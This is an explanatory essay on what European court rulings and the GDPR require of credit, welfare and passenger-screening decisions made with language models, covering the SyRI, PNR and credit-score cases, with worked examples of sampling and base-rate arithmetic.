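# What European rulings on automated scoring and profiling demand of decisions made with language models

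## The legal rules and how a language model decides about a person

Automated scoring uses a computer program to give people a number that predicts how they will behave, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It is a form of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Banks, telephone companies and mail-order shops rely on scores to choose customers, and public bodies have used similar models to choose people to investigate. Since 2020 European courts have ruled on a Dutch model that flagged possible welfare fraud, on the screening of airline passengers and on credit scores. In those rulings they worked out what explanation, human review and accuracy people can demand.

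The leading rulings all concerned older systems, not language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Given a file about a person and an instruction, a language model can also return a score, a ranking or a decision, but it works quite differently. Whether a bank, an employer or a public body that uses one can meet the courts' demands depends partly on the wording of a few articles of law and partly on how the model produces an answer from the file.

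Ana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a loan. Her file shows that she made two late payments in the past year and has been in her job for eight months. The bank's language model gives her a score of 54. The bank requires at least 60, so it turns her down.

### The GDPR on profiling and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, puts most of its duties on the controller, the body that determines why and how to process the data. In Ana's case, the controller is the bank. Article 4(4) defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict matters such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The Court of Justice of the European Union reproduced this definition in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), along with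 the other provisions that matter for scoring. The definition does not depend on the technique, so it covers both a table of points and a neural network. Producing Ana's score of 54 is profiling because the score predicts her reliability as a borrower.

Under the main rule, Article 22(1), people have a right not to face decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, such as profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" matters because a bank that places an employee between the score and the refusal letter can argue that Article 22 no longer applies. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives two examples of such decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. If nobody at the bank looked at Ana's file, her case closely matches the first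 example.

Paragraph 2 allows such decisions if they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, paragraph 3 requires the controller to provide safeguards. Ana must at least be able to express her point of view, contest the decision and have a human at the bank intervene. If a law authorises the decision, that law must itself set out the safeguards.

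Paragraph 4 bars decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless suitable safeguards exist and either the person has explicitly consented or a law in the substantial public interest permits it. A lender that uses a fixed form can keep such data out fairly easily. This is harder with a language model that processes letters and emails, because if Ana wrote that she paid late because of an illness, her letter would contain health data.

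Articles 13 to 15 set out what the controller must tell the person. Article 13 applies to data that the controller collects from the person, like the employment details Ana typed into the application form. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a payment record bought from a credit agency. Both require the controller to disclose, without being asked, that it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences for the person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to the same information on request. The duty applies "at least in those cases", so it could also extend to profiling that does not meet every condition of Article 22(1). Trade secrets can limit the right of access, but under recital 63 they should not lead a controller to refuse all information.

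Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the suitable safeguards, but none of these articles uses the word "explanation". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create rights on their own, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. In 2025 the Court of Justice found one in Article 15(1)(h).

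This wording may change. In October 2026, member state governments agreed on a negotiating position for amendments to the GDPR, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own position.

### The courts and whom their rulings bind

Europe has two systems for protecting fundamental rights, each with its own court. The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg has the final say on what the Convention means, and its judgments bind the state or states concerned, according to the Council of Europe's glossary. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights dates from 2000. Its drafters based it largely on the Convention, but it is part of the law of the 27-member EU, and the Court of Justice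 in Luxembourg interprets it. Article 7 of the Charter protects private life and Article 8 protects personal data.

Under Article 51, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *Article 51*, the Charter applies to the EU's own institutions and to the member states "only when they are implementing Union law". The European Commission's *When does the Charter apply?* gives the example of a national authority applying an EU regulation. The GDPR is such a regulation, so a data protection authority that takes up Ana's complaint has to respect the Charter. Outside EU law, people rely on their national constitution and the Convention. Article 51 does not mention private companies, and the Charter matters for a bank mainly because the Court of Justice interprets the GDPR in light of the fundamental rights that the regulation protects.

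The cases on passenger data and credit scores reached the Court of Justice as requests for a preliminary ruling. In this procedure, a national court asks the Court of Justice what a provision of EU law means, or whether an EU act is valid, waits for the answer, and then decides the dispute itself in accordance with the ruling. The ruling also binds other national courts when a similar issue comes before them, as a note to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a Vienna court decided to refer its questions in February 2022 and received the answer three years later, partly because the Court of Justice suspended the case until it had ruled in the case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

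A ruling about an Austrian credit score can govern a dispute about a language model in another country. Suppose a court in Lisbon has to decide what an employer must tell a rejected candidate about a ranking that a language model produced. The Court of Justice already interpreted "logic involved" in the Austrian case, and the Lisbon court has to apply that interpretation. The parties can still argue about whether the issue is similar enough, or the court can refer a new question. The 2020 judgment on the Dutch welfare model came from a district court in The Hague, which applied the Convention. Courts in other countries may find its reasoning persuasive but need not follow it.

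### From a file to a score

A traditional credit scorecard is a table of points. SCHUFA now calculates its score from twelve criteria, on a scale of 100 to 999. PwC Legal lists some of the values. Consumers with no payment disruptions (such as defaults, debt collection or insolvency) get 264 points for that criterion. Those who have just resolved a disruption get 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a disruption is unresolved. Anyone with the table and the person's file can redo the sum and see that a freshly settled default earns 164 points fewer than a clean record. SCHUFA's previous method, which drew on about 250 data points, was harder to follow.

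A language model consists of layers of small computing units and contains no such table. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Developers do not set the weights by hand. Instead, the model processes billions or trillions of examples during training, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to reduce the error, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes in its opening chapter. Further training, some of it on human feedback, makes the model useful for particular tasks. Any pattern the model uses to separate good borrowers from bad ones came out of this process, and nobody wrote it down. After training, the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again or the supplier replaces it. The bank may never have the weights, because many developers only offer access to their models over the internet.

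What the bank does control is the prompt, the text that goes into the model. For Ana it might consist of an instruction to assess her ability to repay and return a number, followed by her application form, her payment record and any correspondence. Barberá (2025), in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a guide commissioned under a programme of the European Data Protection Board, sets out the steps from there. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. As these numbers pass through the layers, a mechanism called attention relates the tokens to one another, so that "late" before "payment" has a different effect from "late" before "shift". The result is a number for every token in the model's vocabulary, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability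 of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

This selection is called sampling, and it makes the result partly random. In an invented example, the model has only three possible tokens for Ana's score, "54", "58" and "61", with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1, the model would return 54 in about 51 percent of runs and 61, which would get Ana her loan, in about 19 percent. Halving the temperature raises the share of 54 to 67 percent and lowers the share of 61 to 9 percent. At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same file gets the same score every time.

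In practice, the commercial services through which customers reach a model can give varying answers even at a temperature of zero, as Thinking Machines noted in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With some models, the customer cannot change the temperature at all. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, cites Microsoft's documentation, which lists temperature among the settings that reasoning models do not support. OpenAI returns an error when a request sent to it directly includes that setting.

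Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the score depends on this text as well as on the file. A chance difference in an early sentence about Ana's job can change the final score.

A language model also differs from a scorecard in what can affect the score. SCHUFA's table uses only twelve criteria. A language model processes the tone of Ana's covering letter or the name of her street together with her payment record, and these details may or may not change the score. The effect of a late payment can also vary with the rest of the file, whereas in a scorecard it is fixed. The bank can list its criteria in the prompt, but the list is only more input and does not guarantee that the model weighs those criteria and no others. A cautious bank could use the model only to extract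 facts from documents, then calculate the score with an ordinary scorecard. The points would then be fixed, but the model could still extract the facts incorrectly.

### Scoring, advising and acting

A model can affect Ana only once someone builds it into a system, with software that feeds it files and uses its output. How much this matters legally depends on what the organisation leaves to the model.

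In the simplest arrangement, the model returns a score of 54, a line of ordinary code compares it with a threshold of 60, and the bank sends a refusal. If one company produces the score and another applies the threshold, each might say the other made the decision. The Court of Justice settled this in 2023. According to its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision in so far as the agency's clients give it a determining role in granting credit.

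A model can also summarise or rank for someone who then decides. A loan officer might read a half-page summary instead of Ana's file, and the summary might open with her late payments but omit the reason for them. An employer might have a model rank 300 applications and read only the top twenty. A human formally takes every decision in these cases, but the loan officer can weigh only what the summary contains, and no human has looked at the candidate ranked 150th. Whether such decisions are "solely" automated is much less clear than for the bare score, and the answer depends more on what the person deciding sees and does than on the software.

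Finally, the model can decide and act. Barberá describes such systems as agents, in which a language model breaks a task into steps, uses tools such as databases and other programs to carry them out, and adjusts its plan to the results. An agent at Ana's bank could request her payslips, query a credit agency, decide on a refusal and send the letter, all before an employee opened the file. That would clearly be an automated decision under Article 22(1). Using an agent also complicates the bank's duties under Articles 13 to 15, because an agent that chooses its own steps may collect different data about Ana than about the next applicant, and the bank has to keep track of what the agent used for each applicant.

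## 2020: SyRI and the demand that a risk model can be checked

The first of these rulings concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), a Dutch government system that was, by the government's account, far simpler than a language model. SyRI compared records that public bodies already held and picked out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to reveal how it did this. On 5 February 2020, the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020), mainly because nobody outside the government, including the court, could check how the system arrived at a risk.

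### How SyRI flagged people

A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to combine their files. The legislation allowed seventeen categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that fell outside these categories.

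A foundation that handles data for the benefits agencies merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the coded records with a risk model. The state told the court that this model consisted of indicators, links and a cut-off point. Each indicator carried points, with more points for less probable ones. A person whose total fell below the cut-off was not a hit. Parliament had seen a few examples of indicators, including a person who rents several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registers multiple vehicles within a short time.

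Suppose that registering several vehicles adds 30 points, a mismatch between two allowances adds 45, and the cut-off is 60. Either fact alone leaves a person below the cut-off, but both together give 75 points and a hit. Anyone who knew these figures could ask why a mismatch adds 45 points and not 25, but SyRI's real figures were secret.

After a hit, the foundation restored the person's name and sent the data to the Minister, where an analysis unit of the Social Affairs Inspectorate decided who was worth investigating. Each person it selected became the subject of a risk report, which went to the bodies in the project and, on request, to the police and prosecutors. A risk report did not prove fraud and could not be the only basis for a penalty. It could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it, although they could ask.

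From 2015 the government launched five projects under the new legislation, including two in Rotterdam, one in Capelle aan den IJssel and one in Haarlem. It confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants objected that officials who look harder in such districts will find more irregularities there, which confirms the districts' reputation.

### Why the court struck the legislation down

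Several civil society organisations sued, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The court turned away two individual claimants, both writers, because they had not shown a concrete link between their lives and the data in SyRI. Almost anyone would have found that hard to show, because the government kept the data used in each project secret.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims it lists and is "necessary in a democratic society". Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The court accepted the state's aim, the economic well-being of the country, and found a pressing social need to act against fraud. It did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as a proper basis in law, because the legislation failed anyway on proportionality,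 which requires a fair balance between fighting fraud and the intrusion into people's lives.

To judge that balance, the court read three principles of EU data protection law into Article 8: transparency, the use of data only for specified purposes, and the collection of no more data than necessary. It added that a state applying new technology has a special responsibility to get the balance right. It took this idea from a European Court of Human Rights judgment about stored DNA profiles.

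On transparency, the court found that the legislation gave no information about the type of algorithm or about which facts could justify concluding that someone posed a higher risk. The state said that the Inspectorate had validated the model, but neither the legislation nor the state's evidence showed how. The court therefore found it difficult to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. No one could tell whether the model treated a low income or a migration background as a sign of fraud, which the court considered a real danger given the amount of data and the use of risk profiles.

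The state pointed out that the analysis unit checked the hits for false positives, people the system had wrongly flagged. The court was not satisfied, because the way the unit made its choices was also secret. The court also objected that no independent party reviewed a project as a whole before it started. Each public body judged only whether its own data were necessary, and the steering group that advised the Minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

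The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants, so the judgment is final. But these bodies kept their general power to exchange data, and the court said that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8. The government later proposed new legislation that is "arguably more invasive", according to *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*.

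The court held that a risk report significantly affects a person even if no investigation follows. It did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR, nor did it rule on the claimants' argument that removing false positives was not meaningful human intervention. Both questions matter for language models, but the court did not need to answer them because Article 8 was enough to decide the case.

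The court also could not establish whether SyRI learned by itself. The government described it as a "simple decision tree", while the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had likened it to self-learning systems. The court assumed that the government was not using deep learning, the technique behind language models, but noted that the legislation left room for it. The legislation therefore failed even though the court assumed that the model was simple. A public body could hardly expect more lenience for a language model, which is harder to check. The EU Court of Justice ruled on self-learning systems in 2022, in a case about airline passengers.

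### The argument for secrecy

The state said it kept the model secret because people who knew the indicators could adjust their behaviour. The court did not deny this, but it called the secrecy a deliberate choice and held the missing information against the state. Without objectively verifiable information, the court could not confirm the state's description of SyRI or conclude that the intrusion was proportionate.

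Human Rights Watch (2020) wrote the next day that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. That is a fair reading, but the court did not demand full publication. It refused to order the state to hand over the models from two projects, partly because the claimants could ask for them in an administrative court. It also left the state an alternative to disclosure, because it faulted the legislation for providing neither insight into the model nor other legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy. The court did not say which safeguards would be enough. It did criticize the lack of independent review, which suggests that an agency could keep some details from the public if an outside body with full access examined the model first.

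The state's argument for secrecy is stronger in one respect for a language model, because someone who knows the prompt can word a letter to suit it without changing any facts about their life. But this doesn't justify hiding which categories of data the model receives or how often it is wrong, since neither would help anyone cheat.

### What a public body would have to disclose

The court's central demand was that someone outside the agency must be able to verify how the system identifies a risk. That demand also applies to language models, although the court never considered one. Suppose Ana, the loan applicant, loses her job and applies for welfare. The city has a language model read her application and answer "investigate" or "do not investigate".

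An outsider who wanted to check that answer would need the exact version of the model and its settings, because the supplier may have replaced the model since. They would also need the full prompt and the text the software entered about Ana, including anything it fetched from other databases. They would need to know what happened to the answer afterwards, for example whether an employee could overrule it and on what grounds. The city would have to show which files it used to test the model, how often the model was wrong and for which groups, and how often the same file produced a different answer. An assurance that experts had validated SyRI did not help the state in court, so a statement that the model "has passed a bias test" would probably not help the city.

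Publishing the prompt alone would reveal much less than publishing SyRI's indicators would have. In the vehicle example, the indicators, points and cut-off determine the result. A prompt to look for undeclared assets assigns no points, and two versions of a model can respond to it differently. Publishing the weights alone would not help much either, since none of them is labelled as an indicator and they produce nothing about Ana without the prompt and her file. With both the weights and the prompt, outsiders could run the model on invented applications and see which ones it flags. They would still need real files and the outcomes of real investigations to tell how often it wrongly flags real applicants.

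Even a model that anyone can read needs such tests. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a simple rule-based risk profile that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 and that contributed to indirect discrimination.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a fraud model meant to be both open and fair, to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had made these selections until then. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* followed the project and described it in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

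The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that makes it easier to see how each fact about an applicant affects the score. Smart Check used fifteen such facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

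The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte approved the plan, but in March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates called for an end to the experiment. The council argued that the model was disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

Early tests showed bias against migrants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model, which also show how much depends on the measure:

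| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. The city decided to equalise the share in the top row, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared.

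In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of people on benefits. The reversed bias is harder to explain. In November 2023 the responsible city official stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly half a million euros. The city went back to caseworkers, whose own selection had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals.

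Smart Check was far more open than SyRI, yet outsiders still struggled to verify it. The city gave journalists its code, documentation and several versions of the model, but they could not check the city's analyses without data on real applicants, which the GDPR barred the city from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals, which the journalists had to trust. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. This happened with a model of just fifteen inputs, so a city using a language model would need to keep its test files, model versions and outputs from the start.

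Amsterdam had also described Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, where Dutch public bodies list the algorithms they use. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* and last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. It still states that Smart Check assesses applications better than staff can. The city had hoped for this before the pilot, but the pilot found no such advantage.

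Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that other entries are incomplete and calls purchased algorithms a blind spot. That is a poor sign for language models, which most public bodies would have to buy. Some algorithms are missing from the register altogether. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December that the Dutch benefits agency still uses an unregistered algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit. The agency uses it to offer these parents help, but in 2025 the Court of Audit warned that colleagues who look for benefit abuse could also read notes from the conversations with parents.

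## 2022: Passenger data and criteria fixed in advance

The Hague court could not establish whether SyRI learned by itself, so it never ruled on whether a state may use a system that does. Two years later, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of that question for air passenger screening in *Ligue des droits humains* (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, 2022). It held that the police must fix their screening criteria in advance, which excludes a system that changes its own criteria without human review. Lawyers disagree about how much machine learning this forbids. The answer matters for language models because they learn patterns from data but usually stop learning before anyone uses them.

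### How the police screen passengers

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which includes the itinerary, contact details and method of payment. The PNR Directive, an EU law from 2016, requires airlines to send these records to national police units called passenger information units. It covers flights between the EU and other countries, and member states may add flights within the EU. Belgium's law also covered trains, buses and ferries. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the law, and in 2019 Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice.

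The screening has two steps. First, software compares every record with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with what the directive calls "pre-determined criteria". In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards quotes a European Commission example of a passenger who flies a route that drug traffickers often use, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. If a record matches a database entry or fits the criteria, the software reports a hit. Second, an officer reviews each hit individually. The unit must complete this review before it may pass the hit to the authorities that can act on it.

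A programmer could write the Commission's example as three conditions in ordinary code. Before the ruling, however, research and policy papers generally discussed the criteria as a likely product of self-learning algorithms, according to Thönnes (2021). The directive does not specify how the units should arrive at their criteria or which data they may use to do so.

### Earlier rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) had already set some requirements in Opinion 1/15, on a planned agreement to send passenger data to Canada. It reasoned that automated analysis of unverified data always produces some errors. The models and criteria therefore had to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person had to re-examine every positive result before the authorities took any measure against a passenger. The court also accepted that Canada could use passenger data to define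 new models and criteria, but did not say whether a person or a program had to define them. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about French and Belgian surveillance laws, it applied similar requirements to the automated analysis of phone and internet data.

The French Constitutional Council had dealt with self-revising algorithms in 2018, when it reviewed a new law that let the administration take some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The law's challengers argued that if an algorithm taught itself, officials would not know which rules had produced a decision. The Council upheld the law on the understanding that the controller defines the rules and criteria in advance. The controller must also have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and intelligibly how it handled their case. An algorithm that can revise its own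 rules without the controller's oversight and approval therefore may not be the sole basis for a decision. The administration also may not decide by algorithm alone if certain official secrets prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

### The two arguments against self-learning systems

In paragraph 194 of its judgment, the Court of Justice held that the word "pre-determined" in the PNR Directive excludes artificial intelligence in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". That process includes the criteria and their weights. For example, a unit might give a last-minute ticket 20 points, and the software might raise this to 40 overnight because several recent suspects booked late. It would then assess the next morning's passengers by a rule that no officer had approved.

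In paragraph 195, the court reasoned that with artificial intelligence it may be impossible to find out why a program reported a hit. The officer's review and later checks on whether the screening was lawful could then become pointless. Passengers might also lose their right to an effective remedy in court, which Article 47 of the Charter guarantees, particularly if they want to challenge a result as discriminatory. A passenger who is told that the software flagged her for paying in cash can produce a card receipt, but she wouldn't know to do so if she were told only that a program had flagged her.

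These arguments apply to different systems. Software that rewrites a short list of readable rules every night is transparent, but its rules are not fixed in advance. A neural network that stops changing after training is stable, but nobody can read its rules.

### What the criteria must look like

Paragraphs 196 to 201 set the requirements for the criteria themselves, which may never rely on race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation. The court extended this ban to indirect discrimination, so a neutrally worded criterion is also unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. A criterion based on home address could do this, as postcodes could have in Amsterdam's Smart Check.

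The criteria must single out people whom the police might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. The units can base the criteria on how passengers prepare for and make a journey, if the authorities' experience links that behaviour to such crimes. The units must also consider exonerating circumstances. A last-minute cash ticket might count for less, for example, if the passenger has flown the same route every month for years. The units must review the criteria regularly, partly to reduce false positives.

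Gerards doubts that this prevents discrimination. In her Verfassungsblog article, she argues that officers who draw on their own experience can also think in stereotypes, so one risk of discrimination may replace another. That is a good reason not to trust a criterion just because a person wrote it. But when a criterion is written down, critics at least know what to test. Anyone who suspects that the cash rule affects one ethnic group more than others can count how often members of each group pay in cash.

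### What reviewers, passengers and judges must be able to learn

Paragraphs 203 to 209 require the officer's review to catch both false positives and discriminatory results. The unit may not forward a hit if the review leaves no reasonable suspicion. Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and the units must document both the automated processing and the review. If the officer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must, where applicable, give preference to the officer's. They may not base a decision that significantly affects a passenger on the automated processing alone, a rule that resembles Article 22 of the GDPR.

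The court did not explain what the review criteria should contain. Christian Thönnes, who had worked on a similar case against the directive, wrote in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that he could not find any such criteria in the judgment. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), he and Niovi Vavoula doubted that officers could engage meaningfully with thousands of false matches. Experiments have also found that reviewers often rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation.

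Under paragraph 210, a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities do not have to disclose the criteria themselves at this stage. If the passenger sues, paragraph 211 entitles the judges to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. The unit's data protection officer must also have access to the criteria, and the national supervisory authority can investigate them.

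The Hague court had not said what could make up for keeping a model secret. In the 2022 passenger data ruling, part of the answer is full access for judges and supervisors, which only works if the agency has criteria it can show them.

### Why most hits are wrong

According to the judgment, human review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the automated hits were wrong for "at least five out of six individuals identified". This figure combines hits from the databases and the criteria, so it does not show how well the criteria alone performed. The court accepted that errors on this scale could limit the system's suitability for fighting crime. It still found the system suitable because the screening had helped to identify some dangerous passengers, but added that this suitability essentially depends on human review working properly.

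Even an accurate system can produce mostly false positives if the people it is meant to find are rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 travellers are real targets, and the system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other travellers | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

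Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged travellers are real targets, or about 8 percent. In general, if b is the share of real targets among all travellers (the base rate), s is the share of targets that the system catches and f is the share of other travellers that it wrongly flags, then

share of flagged people who are real targets = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

A system that wrongly flags just one innocent traveller in a thousand can still flag more innocent travellers than dangerous ones, because so many travellers are innocent. An officer who overlooks this and concludes that a flagged traveller is almost certainly dangerous commits the base-rate fallacy.

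Catching all 100 targets would raise the share only from 8 to 9 percent, while halving the wrong flags would raise it to 15 percent. If officers made a second check that cleared nine out of ten wrongly flagged travellers and kept every real target, 100 innocent people and 90 targets would remain, and nearly half of the forwarded hits would be right. To do this, the officers would need information that the software did not have, or a better way of judging the same information.

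Real targets may be much rarer than one in 10,000. In the Canadian case, the Commission told the court that processing passenger data had enabled, among other results, 178 arrests among 28 million travellers in a year. That is about one in 157,000. Arrests may be a poor measure of the number of targets, but if targets were that rare, fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged by the system in the example would be real targets.

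In their Verfassungsblog article, Thönnes and Vavoula criticise the court for never addressing the base-rate fallacy, although someone raised it at the hearing, and for not saying how many false positives would be too many. Their criticism is fair, because the court relied mainly on reviewers to catch errors, but the arithmetic shows that much of the problem comes from searching a very large group for very few people.

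The result is different for welfare or credit. If 3 percent of applicants commit fraud, the same system would be correct for 97 percent of the people it flagged. If it wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest applicants instead of 0.1 percent, that figure would fall to 22 percent. A bank or welfare office therefore needs to know how common defaults or fraud are among its own applicants, as well as the supplier's error rates.

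### Two readings of the ban

On the day of the judgment, Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, announced in a press release titled *Court ruling on passenger data* that black-box machine-learning algorithms could not assign risk values to passengers. On this reading, the ruling amounts to a ban on machine learning in passenger screening, at least until someone can explain such a system's results well enough for a court to examine them.

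Thönnes reads the judgment more narrowly in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. He argues that, strictly speaking, the court banned only algorithms that can change their criteria without human intervention or review, or that are too opaque for people to challenge effectively. He thought in 2022 that the ban might cover most available AI software. But he warned that security agencies could get around it with "the right AI systems", for instance if people intervene during learning or if the software can give satisfactory reasons. Gerards finds the passage ambiguous and concludes that the court seems to accept machine-learned criteria only under very strict conditions.

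The ambiguity is partly grammatical. Paragraph 194 mentions self-learning systems, adds "machine learning" in brackets, and then continues with "capable of modifying" the process without human review. Those last words could describe all machine learning, or they could limit the ban to machine learning that does this. Many systems stop changing once training ends, so the words would be inaccurate as a description of all machine learning, which favours the narrower reading. The opacity argument in paragraph 195 has no such limit, however, and a system that never changes can still be impossible to explain. An agency whose system falls outside the ban in paragraph 194 may therefore still fail under paragraph 195.

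A year later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a conditional approach. It struck down provisions that allowed police in the states of Hesse and Hamburg to analyse stored personal data automatically (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023). Hesse used software from the American company Palantir. According to *Artificial intelligence in court*, published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, this software was only an algorithm, but the law was broad enough to permit artificial intelligence, so the court set its standards with it in mind.

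The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) cited paragraph 195 and shared the concern that the results of machine learning can become very hard to check, but it allowed the police to use self-learning systems if special procedural safeguards make up for the reduced scrutiny. It added that users may be largely unable to check a complex system even if programmers have fixed all its functions in advance. For more complex software, lawmakers may have to arrange for the state to monitor its performance over time. The ruling applied the German constitution and does not settle what the PNR Directive means, but it suggests that a court can take opacity seriously without banning machine learning altogether.

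### A language model with frozen weights

Suppose a passenger information unit gives a language model one booking record at a time and asks whether to flag the passenger. The unit runs its own copy of the model, and the weights do not change. On the narrow reading, paragraph 194 permits this. Nobody reviewed the model's criteria one by one, but training ended before the first record arrived, and the unit could test the model before using it. On the broad reading, paragraph 194 prohibits it, because the unit is still using machine learning to assess people, regardless of when the learning stopped.

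If the unit reaches the model over the internet, the supplier may replace it with a new version, and the assessment can then change even if nobody at the unit changes anything. The supplier's engineers will presumably have tested the new version, which is a form of human review, but the directive gives the task of setting and reviewing the criteria to the passenger information units, together with the authorities that use the results. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model may not know that the police use it to screen passengers. To stay in control, the unit would need a contract that lets it keep one version, and would have to test any replacement before switching.

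Some systems also store notes from earlier cases and add them to later prompts. The model's weights don't change, but it may treat a passenger differently because of earlier hits. If no officer approves the notes, such a system comes close to what paragraph 194 forbids, even on the narrow reading. The same would be true if the unit regularly retrained the model on its reviewers' decisions without checking what had changed.

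When a language model's output is sampled, the model can flag a record in one run and clear it in the next. This does not make it a self-learning system, since the model does not change between runs. But it is hard to call a criterion pre-determined if whether someone meets it depends on chance.

The greatest difficulty is that the model's criteria may exist only in its weights. Freezing the weights fixes the criteria in one sense, but an officer still cannot look up whether a cash payment counts against a passenger or a long history of similar trips counts in her favour. Tests on invented records would reveal some patterns, including some discriminatory ones, but would not produce a complete list of criteria. If a passenger sued, the unit could give the judges the weights, the prompt and the test results. It is doubtful that this would count as an opportunity to examine the criteria, because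 the judges would still have to infer them.

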